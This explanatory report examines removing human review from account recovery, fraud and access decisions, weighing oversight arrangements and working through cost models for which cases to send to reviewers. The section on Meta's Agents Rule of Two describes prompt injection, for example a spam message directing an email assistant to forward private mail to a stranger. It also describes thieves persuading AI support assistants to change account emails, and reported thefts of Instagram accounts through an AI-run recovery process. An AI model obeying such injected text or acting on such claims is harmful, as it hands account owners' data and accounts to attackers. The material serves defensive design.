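# Removing human review from account security, fraud and access decisions: where automation fails and what oversight should remain

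## Automated security decisions and what human reviewers do

An automated decision is one that software makes and carries out without a person judging the case first. Banks, shops, social networks and employers use automated decisions to control who can log in, whose money can move and who can open which files. In human review, the older arrangement, a person examines a single case and has the authority, time and information to change its outcome. Many organisations use both. How much review they can safely remove depends on the kind of decision and on what their reviewers do besides approving and refusing.

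### Three families of decision

Account recovery is how someone who cannot log in regains access to an account. Suppose a shop's customer drops her phone in a lake and loses the app that produced her login codes. Those codes were her second factor, the proof of identity that a service requires in addition to a password. The shop must now decide whether the person writing to its support desk is the customer or a thief. If it lets a thief in, the thief gains control of her account, which is called an account takeover.

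Fraud decisions concern money and accounts already in use. Suppose a bank receives a request at three in the morning to pay €900 to an unfamiliar shop abroad. The bank can let the payment through, refuse it, or place a hold on it, which stops it for a limited time. It can also freeze the whole account while it investigates.

Access decisions determine what a person or program may do inside a system. For example, an employer gives a new accountant access to the payroll software on her first day and removes it on her last. In between, security software may block her access within seconds if her login appears to come from a stolen laptop.

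All three families can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when the system treats a legitimate customer or action as fraudulent or hostile. A false negative, or miss, occurs when it lets a fraudulent or hostile action through. For the customer with the drowned phone, a false positive means that she stays locked out, and a false negative means that a thief gets in. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in a law review article, *Humans in the Loop*, that tuning a system to miss fewer real cases will typically produce more false alarms. The number of each mistake also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are fraudulent or hostile.

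Which mistake does more harm depends on the type of decision. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards institute wrote for online access to government systems, state that failing to cancel a compromised credential usually does more damage than cancelling a good one by mistake. The mistakes are harder to rank when a bank freezes money, because the bank may be unable to tell a hold that stops a thief from one that stops a rent payment.

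### One password reset, from request to complaint

Suppose the customer has also forgotten her password and has no other way to log in. The shop then needs other evidence that she is the account holder, which NIST classes as account recovery. If she could still log in another way, NIST would not class setting a new password as account recovery, because she could prove her identity as usual.

Fixed rules, statistical models, AI support assistants and people can all take part in security decisions. A fixed rule is a condition written in advance that gives the same result for the same input. A statistical model calculates a score from patterns in past data. An AI support assistant answers customers in conversation and can act on their accounts. The people involved are usually support agents or fraud analysts.

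| Step | Fixed rule | Statistical model | AI support assistant | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Gives the same reply whether or not the account exists | Compares device and location with the account's history | Works out from ordinary language what the customer wants | Asks about anything that sounds odd |
| Identity check | Accepts or rejects a code | Produces a risk score | Guides the customer through the check | Compares documents, or calls a number on file |
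| Decision | Applies a condition | Sorts the case by risk | Chooses among the actions open to it | Weighs facts that no rule covers |
| Action | Sends a single-use link, or imposes a wait | Can lengthen the wait for a risky case | Carries out the reset during the chat | Carries out the reset by hand, or declines |
| Notice to the owner | Writes to the addresses on file | Adds little | Explains the notice to an owner who asks | Telephones the owner in a serious case |
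| Complaint | Locks the account when the owner disputes the reset | Ranks complaints by urgency | Takes down the facts and opens a case | Reopens the decision and can reverse it |

Fixed rules handle more of this work than their simplicity suggests. The *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends giving the same reply whether or not an account exists, so that a stranger cannot use the form to find out who is a customer. It also advises not changing the account until the person presents a valid token, a random code that works once and then expires. The token rule is an example of a checkpoint, a point in a workflow where an action cannot proceed until it passes a named check by a person or a fixed rule.

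The service applies the statistical model when the customer types her username. Her browser also sends information such as her network address and the type of device. *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the service then compares these features with the account's history and calculates a risk score. At low risk the recovery proceeds as normal. At medium risk the customer has to pass an extra test, perhaps a question about the account, and at high risk the service may block the attempt. The researchers looked for this behaviour at five large services and confirmed it at Google, LinkedIn and Amazon.

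Their tests of Google, which ran from October 2021 to March 2022, show how much can depend on the score. In one set-up, the account had a phone number as its second factor, and the tester had no access to the account's own email. From a familiar browser, the tester could confirm the phone, register a new email address and receive a reset link there after 48 hours. During the wait, Google notified the owner, who could stop the process. The tester could not use this method from an unfamiliar browser. Google's procedure sometimes changed from one day to the next for the same account and device, so these details may no longer be accurate. Even so, a customer who has lost her devices has also lost the familiar signals that would have distinguished her from a thief.

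An AI support assistant can also take a request in ordinary words and act on it. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced an assistant that can reset passwords and typically responds in under five seconds. The company had also begun offering it to some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in. The speed helps a customer whose phone has been ruined by water. But a thief can easily make up a convincing story about a lost phone, so the conversation alone cannot serve as the identity check.

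NIST requires providers to notify the account owner after every account recovery and to include contact details the owner can use to dispute it. If the provider has only one electronic address on file and sent the recovery code there, it must also notify the owner by post. Otherwise a thief who controls that address would receive both the code and the warning.

A complaint can reverse an automated decision, but it also raises a new identity problem because two people may now claim the same account, each calling the other an impostor. A rule can lock the account during the dispute, but deciding between the claimants may require evidence that the original workflow never collected.

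### The jobs of a reviewer

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that people fill in automated systems, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy. In account security, five jobs matter most, and one employee often does all five without anyone having written them down.

The most visible job of human reviewers is judging unusual cases. For example, a customer may have no familiar device but be able to describe last month's order and send a photograph of the receipt, and a support agent can decide whether that is enough. Figures on this job are scarce, but some of the closest come from Michigan, where the state unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, MIDAS flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked. When no reply came, it charged them with fraud and began to take their tax refunds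 and wages, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of findings in which a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what review adds, and 44% is a dreadful error rate for accusations of fraud. Still, the state settled a class action by committing to involve a person in every fraud determination.

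Noticing a pattern across cases is a separate skill. An agent who handles forty resets in a day may see that six came from employees of the same firm. Each request was plausible, but the six together are suspicious. Software can be better at some of this. Meta reports that its systems stopped an account takeover by combining a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, none of which would have worried a person reviewing the account. This is the company's own example, and it concerns patterns in customers' behaviour. Finding patterns in the software's mistakes requires someone independent of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks at results over days or weeks and leads to a redesign.

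Reviewers can also refuse instructions that make no sense. If a faulty data file marks every account opened on a certain Tuesday as fraudulent, software that freezes marked accounts will freeze them all, while a clerk with the same list would probably call someone to check. But having staff doesn't guarantee that anyone will refuse, since a confident caller can talk a support agent into an absurd exception.

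Someone also has to answer for the result. Crootof and colleagues accept that a reviewer may fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, she becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for an outcome she could not have changed. An organisation that keeps a person in this position can truthfully report that a human approved every case, but it has no human review in the sense used here.

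Finally, a reviewer gives the customer someone to contact. Customers who can no longer log in have often also lost the usual way to complain. They may want an explanation as much as a reversal, so the employee who answers them needs to see how the system reached its decision and have the authority to change it.

A company that removes its reviewers removes all five jobs they do. The business case usually counts only the judging of individual cases, because that job has a cost per case and an error rate. Meta's announcement is a partial exception. Its stated gains are mostly in speed, accuracy and the number of languages covered, but the company also says that people will keep a key role in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Human review also takes time. Crootof and colleagues count this friction as a role in its own right, since many harms depend on speed.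 It is also among the easiest roles to replace. Google's 48-hour wait, for example, created a delay without a reviewer.

### Three arrangements of oversight

Human oversight is broader than human review. Gaube and colleagues define it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce an AI system's risks by monitoring the system and intervening when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Oversight does not have to involve a person in every case, and there are three common ways to arrange it.

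One form of oversight is to have a person approve each action, which engineers call "human in the loop". Because writers use that phrase loosely, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test instead. If the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, the person is a gate. A mandatory signature therefore counts as a gate even when signing has become routine. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, consider approval of each action the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and warn that it decays into rubber-stamping as volume grows. In their example, a lender's software proposes account freezes and other measures, and a person reviews about 300 proposals a day, which allows about 96 seconds for each over eight hours.

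Under such pressure, reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related "approval fatigue," in which people who must answer one permission request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. An approval gate therefore can't guarantee that the person who acted on a case thought about it.

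In a second arrangement, "human on the loop", the software acts by default while a person monitors it and can intervene. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead, whereas at a gate it would wait. An analyst who watches a queue of fraud alerts and can cancel a freeze before it takes effect is a switch. The account owner was in effect also a switch during Google's 48-hour wait, but only if she read the notices. The arrangement saves labour, but people become less attentive over a long shift, and frequent alerts make this worse. Some actions also happen too fast for a person to stop. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, before the driver can correct it. Similarly, when software revokes an employee's access in under a second, the person monitoring it can restore the access afterwards but cannot prevent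 the interruption.

In the remaining arrangement, people exercise judgement before and after the software acts. An accountable person sets pre-authorised limits within which the software may act alone, and later reviews the totals. She may also re-examine a selection of completed automated decisions, called an audit sample. Darapaneni and colleagues call this arrangement "over the loop". The related term "human-in-command", which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) takes from European Union guidelines of 2019, means that people keep ultimate authority even when the system acts autonomously. Setting limits works at any speed and volume, but individual harm comes to light late. A review on Friday can change how the software behaves next week, but it doesn't help a customer whose account the software froze on Monday unless someone also reopens her case.

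Baum and Laux stress that the same person can have different oversight roles for different parts of one system, so an organisation can choose an arrangement for each action instead of one for the whole workflow. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend matching oversight to the stakes, with individual approval for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable customers. They consider it impossible to approve every step an AI agent takes in a long task, and suggest requiring approval for certain classes of action instead. For example, a shop could let its AI support assistant send reset links to addresses already on file, up to a daily maximum, while an analyst watches for sudden bursts of requests and halts them. The shop could require a person's approval before a second factor is removed.

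## Deciding which actions may run without a person

To choose how each action is overseen, a company needs to know what it would gain and lose by removing human review. The gains are large enough that keeping a person at every step is hard to justify.

### The case for full automation

Software works at any hour and can serve thousands of customers at once. For someone locked out at midnight, an answer within five seconds may be worth more than a careful answer days later. Speed also limits losses, because a thief inside an account can spend money or copy messages while the case waits in a queue. Meta says its newer content moderation systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage was around 80 languages. Few companies could hire reviewers for all of those languages at every hour. Software can also treat cases as consistently at the end of the day as at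 the start. This advantage is clearest for fixed rules, since an AI support assistant may respond differently to two wordings of the same request.

Meta has measured some of these gains itself. In December 2025, its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* reported that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in a year, and that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. A relative rise of 30% could mean that success went from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%, and Meta doesn't give the starting rate. The figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from AI. Meta introduced passkeys on Facebook the same year, which let people sign in with a fingerprint, face or device PIN and may have prevented some of the hacks.

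In March 2026, Meta further reported that in early tests its newer systems found and dealt with 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The systems also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Meta doesn't define that rate. If it means the share of removed posts that broke no rule, then removing twice as many posts at 40% of the old rate would reduce wrongful removals by only 20%. Meta also doesn't say how many legitimate messages its systems treated as scams, or how many scams the review teams caught and the software missed.

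Most of the March figures concern posts and scams, so they are weak evidence about account recovery. Meta reports the support assistant's speed and says most people who gave feedback had a positive experience, but people who gave up may not have left feedback. Meta doesn't report how often the assistant lets in a thief or turns away an owner. In December, Meta said it was avoiding mistaken account closures "better than ever before" but gave no number.

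The other main argument for automation is that human staff can be deceived or bribed. The cleaning-products maker Clorox alleges that a caller deceived its outsourced help desk in 2023. Coinbase (2025), a US cryptocurrency exchange, said in a filing with the US securities regulator that someone had paid several contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to collect customer information from systems they used for their jobs. The stolen data included home addresses, images of passports and driving licences, account balances and transaction histories.

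Coinbase's security monitoring had detected staff accessing data without a business reason, and the company had dismissed them. But Coinbase concluded that these incidents were part of a single campaign only after it received an extortion email on 11 May 2025. Its entry in the State of Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* (2025) dates the breach to 26 December 2024, four and a half months earlier, and lists 69,461 people affected. Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) recorded $307 million in expenses from the theft, or about $4,400 per person affected.

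Fortune (2025) reported that the data helped the criminals deceive customers by posing as Coinbase agents. Coinbase said it intended to reimburse retail customers who had sent the criminals money. An unnamed person familiar with the incident told Fortune that the criminals had also targeted other outsourced support firms, sometimes successfully.

The bribery of Coinbase's support staff is a strong reason to restrict what support staff can see, but a weaker reason to remove their judgement. According to Coinbase's filing, the bribed staff never had access to customers' funds, and the thieves obtained no passwords or private keys (the secret codes that control cryptocurrency). An AI support assistant with the same access to customer records would need similar restrictions, because an attacker could try to persuade it to disclose them.

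### Objections and replies

When software makes the same mistake consistently, an attacker who finds it can keep exploiting it. Suppose one of a help desk's twenty agents believes a particular false story about a lost phone. A thief who reaches an agent at random succeeds in about one call out of twenty, and each failed call gives the company a chance to notice him. If an AI support assistant accepts the same story, he can succeed every time and share the wording with others. In 2026 attackers exploited one weakness in an AI-run recovery process to steal over 20,000 Instagram accounts (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*).

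A correction to software also takes effect everywhere at once, while retraining twenty agents takes weeks and may not work on all of them. But someone must first discover the fault, and a cap on how many actions the software may take in an hour limits the damage in the meantime. Accuracy tests still don't prove that the software is safe. Meta plans to deploy its new enforcement systems once they consistently perform better than its current methods. Such a comparison mostly measures typical cases, whereas an attacker looks for the unusual case that gets through.

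Another objection is that errors go unnoticed when the victim has nobody to tell. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) draws on Canadian news reports to describe the case of Jasmine Ault of Toronto, who found in September 2026 that Meta had shut down her Facebook and Instagram accounts. She could reach only AI chatbots, and they couldn't resolve the problem. Within minutes of appealing, she was told that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. Meta never told her which rule her Facebook account had broken. The reports don't establish whether the ban was a mistake or whether an employee looked at the appeal. If it was a mistake, she could not reach anyone who could correct it, and a company that counts mistakes by successful appeals would record the ban as a correct decision.

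A company can automate without this silence by offering a separate way to complain, and it can re-examine an audit sample whether or not anyone has complained. A company with human reviewers but no working complaints channel would also miss many of its errors. The objection is therefore strongest against actions that cut off the customer's means of complaining.

Critics also worry that nobody answers for an automated result. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide to deploying AI agents, says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI sells the technology behind such agents, so it has an interest in placing responsibility on its customers, but the principle gives regulators and courts someone to pursue. The guide also recommends naming an accountable owner for every deployment and keeping evidence of who authorised the work, what the agent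 did and what changed. But naming an owner doesn't help a customer whose account has been frozen unless the owner has the time and authority to reverse the decision. An owner who lacks either may be blamed for thousands of decisions they couldn't correct.

Finally, staff may lose the skill to step in. An employee who judges forty recovery requests a day learns what a true story usually sounds like, and may forget it after a year of seeing two a month. This is plausible, but neither Meta's figures nor Coinbase's experience tests it, so the size of the effect in account security is a guess. OpenAI recommends that companies run response drills before giving agents broad autonomy, including one for an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Such drills give staff practice in stopping an agent, but to stay good at judging customers, staff would also need a regular supply of ordinary cases. The company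 could send them some that the software could have handled.

The arguments for automation are mainly about typical cases and the objections are mainly about what happens after an error, so how much the objections matter depends on the action. Almost none of them matter much when software sends a receipt twice, but most of them matter when it gives a thief control of an account.

### Five questions about each action

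A company can sort its actions by asking:

1. Can someone undo the action, and how fast?
2. Does the requester profit from an error?
3. How quickly must the action happen?
4. Who bears the error, and can they report it?
5. Can a fixed rule verify the key condition?

Undoing an action means restoring the customer's position, which can be much harder than restoring a setting. A support agent can put back an old email address in a minute, but a thief may have read the customer's messages in the meantime. OpenAI's guide suggests looking at an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before it meets another independent decision. This prevents a designer from approving a dangerous sequence because each step looks harmless by itself. If software can change an email address and then send a password reset link to the new one, the company should judge the change of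 address as though it handed over the account.

What a requester can gain from an error matters because it affects how often errors happen. Hardly anyone tries to provoke errors in receipts, so a test on last month's requests should predict next month's error rate fairly well. Where an error yields money or an account, attackers will keep trying until they find a request that works, so the same test is a poor predictor. The gain isn't always financial, since a former partner may want to close someone's account out of spite.

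Urgency is a reason to automate an action only if waiting does harm. An instant payment can leave the bank before a person has opened the case. A change of email address can usually wait a day, even if the customer says it can't, since a thief posing as the customer has good reason to say the same. When an action is both urgent and hard to undo, the company should look for a milder action that buys time, such as suspending an account instead of closing it.

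A company soon learns of errors that cost it money, but it learns of errors that cost a customer money only if the customer notices and can reach someone. If an action may also prevent the customer from complaining, the check needs to come before the action, because the company may not hear about the error afterwards.

The last question is what software can prove and what it can only estimate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the AI model inside an agent as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and enforce security rules outside it. For example, an AI support assistant could request a reset link, but the mail system would send it only to the address on file, so a thief could not change the destination by persuading the assistant. OpenAI similarly distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment threshold, from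 advisory checks, such as a second AI model that recommends escalating a case. It warns against relying only on advisory checks to prevent anything that must not happen automatically.

A fixed rule still has to test the right condition. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. A rule that checks only the supplier and the amount could allow the renewal, even though nobody has authorised the agent to sign a new contract. Similarly, in account recovery, a correct code proves that someone controls the phone or mailbox that received it, but it is evidence that they own the account only if the owner had registered that phone or mailbox beforehand.

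### Eight actions sorted

The answers lead to one of four assignments. An action runs alone when a fixed rule can verify the key condition and an error would do almost no harm. It runs within pre-authorised limits when errors are easy to reverse and the limits can keep the total damage small. Approval by a person suits questions that a reviewer can settle by checking evidence. The software collects the evidence and proposes an action, then waits for consent. A decision by a person is better where the evidence is in dispute or one mistake would harm many people. In that case, the software may gather facts but proposes nothing.

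The table applies the questions to a typical online service. A session is a login that stays active until the user logs out or the service ends it.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Does the requester profit from an error? | How quickly? | Who bears the error, and can they report it? | Can a fixed rule verify the condition? | Assignment and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend a receipt | No, but the harm is slight | Hardly | Minutes | Customer; yes | Yes: the receipt goes to the address on file | Runs alone: an error costs almost nothing |
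| Unlock after failed logins | Yes, in seconds | Yes: more guesses at the password | Minutes | Owner; only if she learns of the guesses | Yes: waiting time and number of attempts | Runs within limits: a cap prevents endless guessing |
| Send a reset link to the address on file | Yes, until someone uses it | Only if he controls the mailbox | Minutes | Owner; yes, if a notice reaches her elsewhere | Yes: the address matches and isn't new | Runs within limits: the rule fixes the destination and a cap prevents floods |
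| Change that address | The setting, yes; a theft, no | Yes: he can take the account | Can wait days | Owner; not if notices go only to the new address | Only if she can confirm through something already on file | A person approves: an error can hand over the account |
| Remove a second factor | The setting, yes; a theft, no | Yes: one barrier fewer | Can wait days | Owner; perhaps too late | Rarely: the lost factor was the proof | A person approves: someone must weigh other evidence |
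| Hold a payment | Yes, though a bill may fall overdue | Rarely | Seconds | Customer and payee; yes, if someone answers | Partly: a score and a maximum length | Runs within limits: a short hold keeps both outcomes open |
| Close an account | Slowly, and perhaps never after deletion | Sometimes: a rival or former partner | No rush once a suspension is in place | Customer; she may lose her way to complain | Rarely: suspicion isn't proof | A person decides: the loss is large and the facts are often in dispute |
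| Revoke every session in an organisation | Access, yes; interrupted work, no | Sometimes: a saboteur | Minutes during an attack | All staff; only if their means of contact still work | No: one alert can't show how far an attack has spread | A person decides: one error stops everyone |

Whether an action can run without a person depends on the details of the request. If a customer can confirm a change of address through her old mailbox and her second factor, the evidence is good enough for a fixed rule to approve the change within limits. The service should still notify the old address and impose a wait. If she has lost access to both, a person needs to review the case. An owner who has passed the usual checks can close her account without anyone's approval, as long as she has some time to change her mind.

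A thief may deceive or bribe the person who approves an action, so adding a person doesn't make the action safe. Approval should be required in addition to the fixed rules, never instead of them. A support agent who approves a change of address should be unable to skip the waiting period or suppress the notice to the owner. Coinbase's bribed staff had no access to funds, which limited the damage they could do, and any approver's powers should be limited for the same reason.

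Holding a payment is the clearest case for acting quickly. Software can place a hold before anyone determines whether the payment is fraudulent, because a hold postpones that decision. The hold needs a maximum length, after which the bank must release or refuse the payment. The threshold for placing a hold must reflect the harm each kind of mistake causes.

Mass revocation of sessions is the hardest action to assign to either software or a person. Waiting for a person may let an attacker spread, but a false alarm would interrupt everyone's work, including the security staff's. OpenAI's guide advises companies to limit automated response to pre-approved containment with clear bounds and to leave material or ambiguous incidents to people. Software could follow this advice by immediately revoking the sessions of a few suspicious accounts while someone on call decides about the rest. The choice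 is harder for a firm with no one on call at night, which might reasonably allow a wider automatic response during those hours, provided that someone has agreed its bounds beforehand.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a shorter test for AI agents. It addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text into an agent's input that makes the agent ignore its developer's instructions or carry out unauthorised tasks. For example, a spam message might instruct an email assistant to forward the user's private mail to a stranger.

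Under the rule, Meta advises giving an agent no more than two of three properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The three properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. A session here means a stretch of work with a fresh memory, and changing state means altering something that persists, such as a customer record. Meta says that an agent that needs all three in one session should not operate autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation".

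Removing any one property breaks the attack on the email assistant. The developer could let the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no private data, where a successful injection would achieve nothing. The developer could also let it send email only to trusted recipients, or require a person to check each draft before it goes out. The rule is appealing because a developer can apply it to a design on paper, without estimating how likely an attack is.

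An AI support assistant for locked-out customers can easily have all three properties, because it reads messages from strangers, consults account records and changes accounts. Meta lists changing contact information and resetting passwords among its assistant's functions. Under the Rule of Two, such an assistant needs human approval or reliable validation. Validation may not be reliable enough to replace human approval. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* reports that Meta blamed the Instagram thefts on the verification systems around the AI model.

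The rule has important gaps when a company applies it to account security. Meta warns that it doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. In account recovery, a thief may not need prompt injection. He can claim to be the owner and ask the assistant to change the email address on the account. The assistant is meant to handle such requests, so the defence against him is a better identity check.

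Who approves an action also matters more than the rule suggests. In one of Meta's examples, a travel assistant asks its user to confirm a reservation or a deposit. That works because the user would suffer from a mistaken booking. When a stranger asks to recover an account, the person in the chat may be a thief, who would approve the request. Approval has to come from an employee, or from the owner through contact details that the service already held.

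Simon Willison, a programmer whose writing on prompt injection helped inspire the rule, raised another problem in *New prompt injection papers*: untrustworthy input combined with the power to change state can do harm even without access to sensitive data. For example, if an assistant cannot read customer records but can lock any account on request, strangers could use it to lock other people out. Meta presents the rule as protection against only the most severe consequences of prompt injection, so limiting a system to two of the properties does not prove that it is safe.

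The rule also does not account for how many people an action affects or how easily someone can undo it. Resending a receipt and closing an account both count as changing state. The rule would let an agent that reads only trusted internal data revoke every session in an organisation, even though one faulty file could make it do so by mistake.

Counting properties within a single session can also miss a danger that builds up across sessions. Suppose a thief persuades an assistant to change the email address on someone's account. The next day, a different agent, which has no memory of that session and takes no input from strangers, sends a reset link to the new address. The second agent satisfies the Rule of Two, but the thief still gets the account. The service can prevent this by recording when and how each address was added, and by refusing to send reset links to a recently added address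 until the owner has had time to object.

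## Calculating which cases to send to a reviewer

Within one type of action, software can estimate how likely each case is to be fraudulent, allow the safest cases, block the most suspicious and send the rest to a reviewer. A company should set the two cutoffs based on the base rate of fraud, the harm from each kind of mistake, and the price and accuracy of a review.

### Why most fraud flags are wrong

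Suppose an online service handles 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent actions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore flags 900 fraudulent actions and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

Legitimate actions outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate can produce more false flags than there are frauds. A supplier could truthfully advertise that this detector flags only 1% of legitimate actions, but eleven out of twelve flags sent to a reviewer would be false. To make half the flags right and still catch 900 frauds, the detector would have to flag about 0.09% of legitimate actions instead of 1%.

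A much larger share of the same detector's flags would be right where fraud is common. Base rates vary widely among the public datasets used in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026). In two days of European card transactions, 492 of 284,807 were fraudulent, or 0.17%. In a set of online payments released for a competition, 20,663 of 590,540 were, or 3.5%. At a base rate of 3.5%, about 77% of the example detector's flags would be right. If fraud fell to 100 cases in a million, fewer than 1% would be. A company that moves a detector to a new product, or keeps it after a wave of fraud has passed, needs to recalculate this share.

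### When to allow, block or review

Suppose a missed fraud costs the company $500 and a wrongful block costs $50. If p is the probability that a case is fraudulent, allowing it costs 500p on average, and blocking it costs 50(1 − p). Blocking is cheaper when:

50(1 − p) < 500p
50 < 550p
p > 50/550, or about 0.09

The average flagged case in the example has a fraud probability of 0.083, just below this threshold. If the software had to treat all flagged cases alike, blocking them would cost $499,500 in wrongful blocks and allowing them would cost $450,000 in fraud, so the company would do slightly better by ignoring the flags. To benefit from the flags, it needs either a score that distinguishes between flagged cases or a person to review them.

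If a reviewer charges $5 a case and never makes a mistake, review costs less than allowing when 5 < 500p, so p must be above 0.01. It costs less than blocking when 5 < 50(1 − p), so p must be below 0.90. The review band is the range between these limits, where review is the cheapest choice.

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose this one misses 10% of the frauds she sees and wrongly blocks 10% of the legitimate cases. A review then costs her fee plus the average cost of her errors:

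5 + 0.1 × 500p + 0.1 × 50(1 − p) = 10 + 45p

Review beats allowing when 10 + 45p < 500p, which gives p > 10/455, or about 0.022. It beats blocking when 10 + 45p < 50 − 50p, which gives p < 40/95, or about 0.42. The range of p in which review is the best choice has shrunk by more than half, mostly at the top. When p is 0.6, the frauds the reviewer misses alone cost an average of $30 per case, while blocking every such case costs an average of $20.

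A company can put its own figures into the general formulas. Let F be the cost of a missed fraud, B the cost of a wrongful block and r the cost of a review. Let m be the share of frauds the reviewer misses and w the share of legitimate cases she blocks.

Lower limit = (r + wB) / ((1 − m)F + wB)
Upper limit = ((1 − w)B − r) / ((1 − w)B + mF)

### What the band means for staffing

The number of staff needed depends on how many cases fall inside the band. The table divides the 10,890 flagged cases into five groups with invented but consistent fraud rates. It assumes six minutes per review and leaves out the 100 frauds the detector missed, because they cost the same in every column.

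| Flagged cases | Share fraudulent | No reviewer | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1.5% | Allow | Review | Allow |
| 3,500 | 4% | Allow | Review | Review |
| 500 | 10% | Block | Review | Review |
| 650 | 60% | Block | Review | Block |
| 240 | 96% | Block | Block | Block |
| Cases reviewed | | 0 | 10,650 | 4,000 |
| Hours of review | | 0 | 1,065 | 400 |
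| Total cost | | $151,000 | $53,750 | $107,050 |

If each reviewer works 150 hours a month, the cases worth reviewing would occupy about seven perfect reviewers or fewer than three fallible ones. The less accurate the reviewers are, the fewer cases are worth sending to them, so their mistakes are a reason to have a smaller team rather than a larger one. If the company sent all 10,890 flags to the fallible reviewers, its total cost would be $149,400, almost as much as with no reviewers at all.

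A review saves most when the expected costs of allowing and blocking are nearly equal, which in this example is near p = 0.09. With the fallible reviewers, reviewing a case saves about $30 in the 10% group and about $8 in the 4% group, so a team short of time should start with the 10% group. If it started with the highest scores, it would use up its hours on cases that the software should block without review.

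Little public evidence exists on how long reviews take. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, uses a median of six minutes but labels the figure an assumption with no public source. Some simulated cases take much longer, so the average is about seven minutes. The simulator also assigns six analysts to a volume of alerts that would fully occupy five, because a team with no spare capacity falls behind whenever many alerts arrive close together.

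In Deng's simulation on the European card data, an average of 46% of transactions needed a person's attention, including random checks, but in the worst 5% of cases every transaction in an hour needed it. A company that hired only enough reviewers for the average workload would have a backlog in those hours.

A backlog also raises the cost of a review, since each extra case delays the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) therefore lets the cost of consulting an expert vary with the experts' workload. In the example, once a review costs more than about $36, sending a case to the fallible reviewer is never worthwhile, whatever its score. A company could narrow the band on busy days and widen it on quiet ones, but two customers with the same score would then be treated differently depending on when they applied.

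### From the reject option to learning to defer

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. A machine that reads handwritten postcodes, for example, could pass a smudged one to a clerk. More rejections mean fewer errors but more work for the clerk, and Chow derived the best rule for balancing the two. The system should answer only if the probability of its most likely answer reaches a threshold set by the relative costs of errors and rejections. If every error costs $100 and every rejection $5, the system should reject whenever its best answer has less than a 95% chance of being right.

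The review band applies the same reasoning to errors that are not equally harmful, so it centres on low probabilities instead of 0.5. Chow's rule does not depend on who receives the rejected case, but a case that is hard for the software to classify may be just as hard for the reviewer.

Learning to defer takes into account how well a human reviewer would perform. In *FiFAR* (2023), Alves, Sampaio and colleagues trace the approach to 2018 work by David Madras and colleagues, who objected that rejection rules ignored this. A learning-to-defer system trains on past cases that include both the correct outcome and a person's decision. During training, it incurs a penalty for its own wrong decisions and for those of the people it defers to, so it learns to defer where the person is more likely to be right. With several reviewers, it can also learn which one to choose.

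How well reviewers detect each type of fraud can change which payments they should see. *PixSim* assumes that its simulated analysts stop 85% of account takeovers, which leave traces such as an unfamiliar device, but only 55% of frauds in which a criminal tricks the customer into authorising the payment herself. It also assumes that they wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. With the example's costs, a suspected takeover should go to a reviewer if its score is between about 0.015 and 0.35, and a suspected trick if its score is between about 0.024 and 0.16. At a score of 0.25, a reviewer should therefore see a suspected takeover, but the software should block a suspected trick.

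### Experiments with simulated analysts

Alves and colleagues at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, tested these ideas in 2023 and 2024. Both experiments used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones. About 1.1% were fraudulent. The researchers had no large record of real analysts' decisions, so they simulated analysts with a formula that made errors more or less likely depending on the details of each application.

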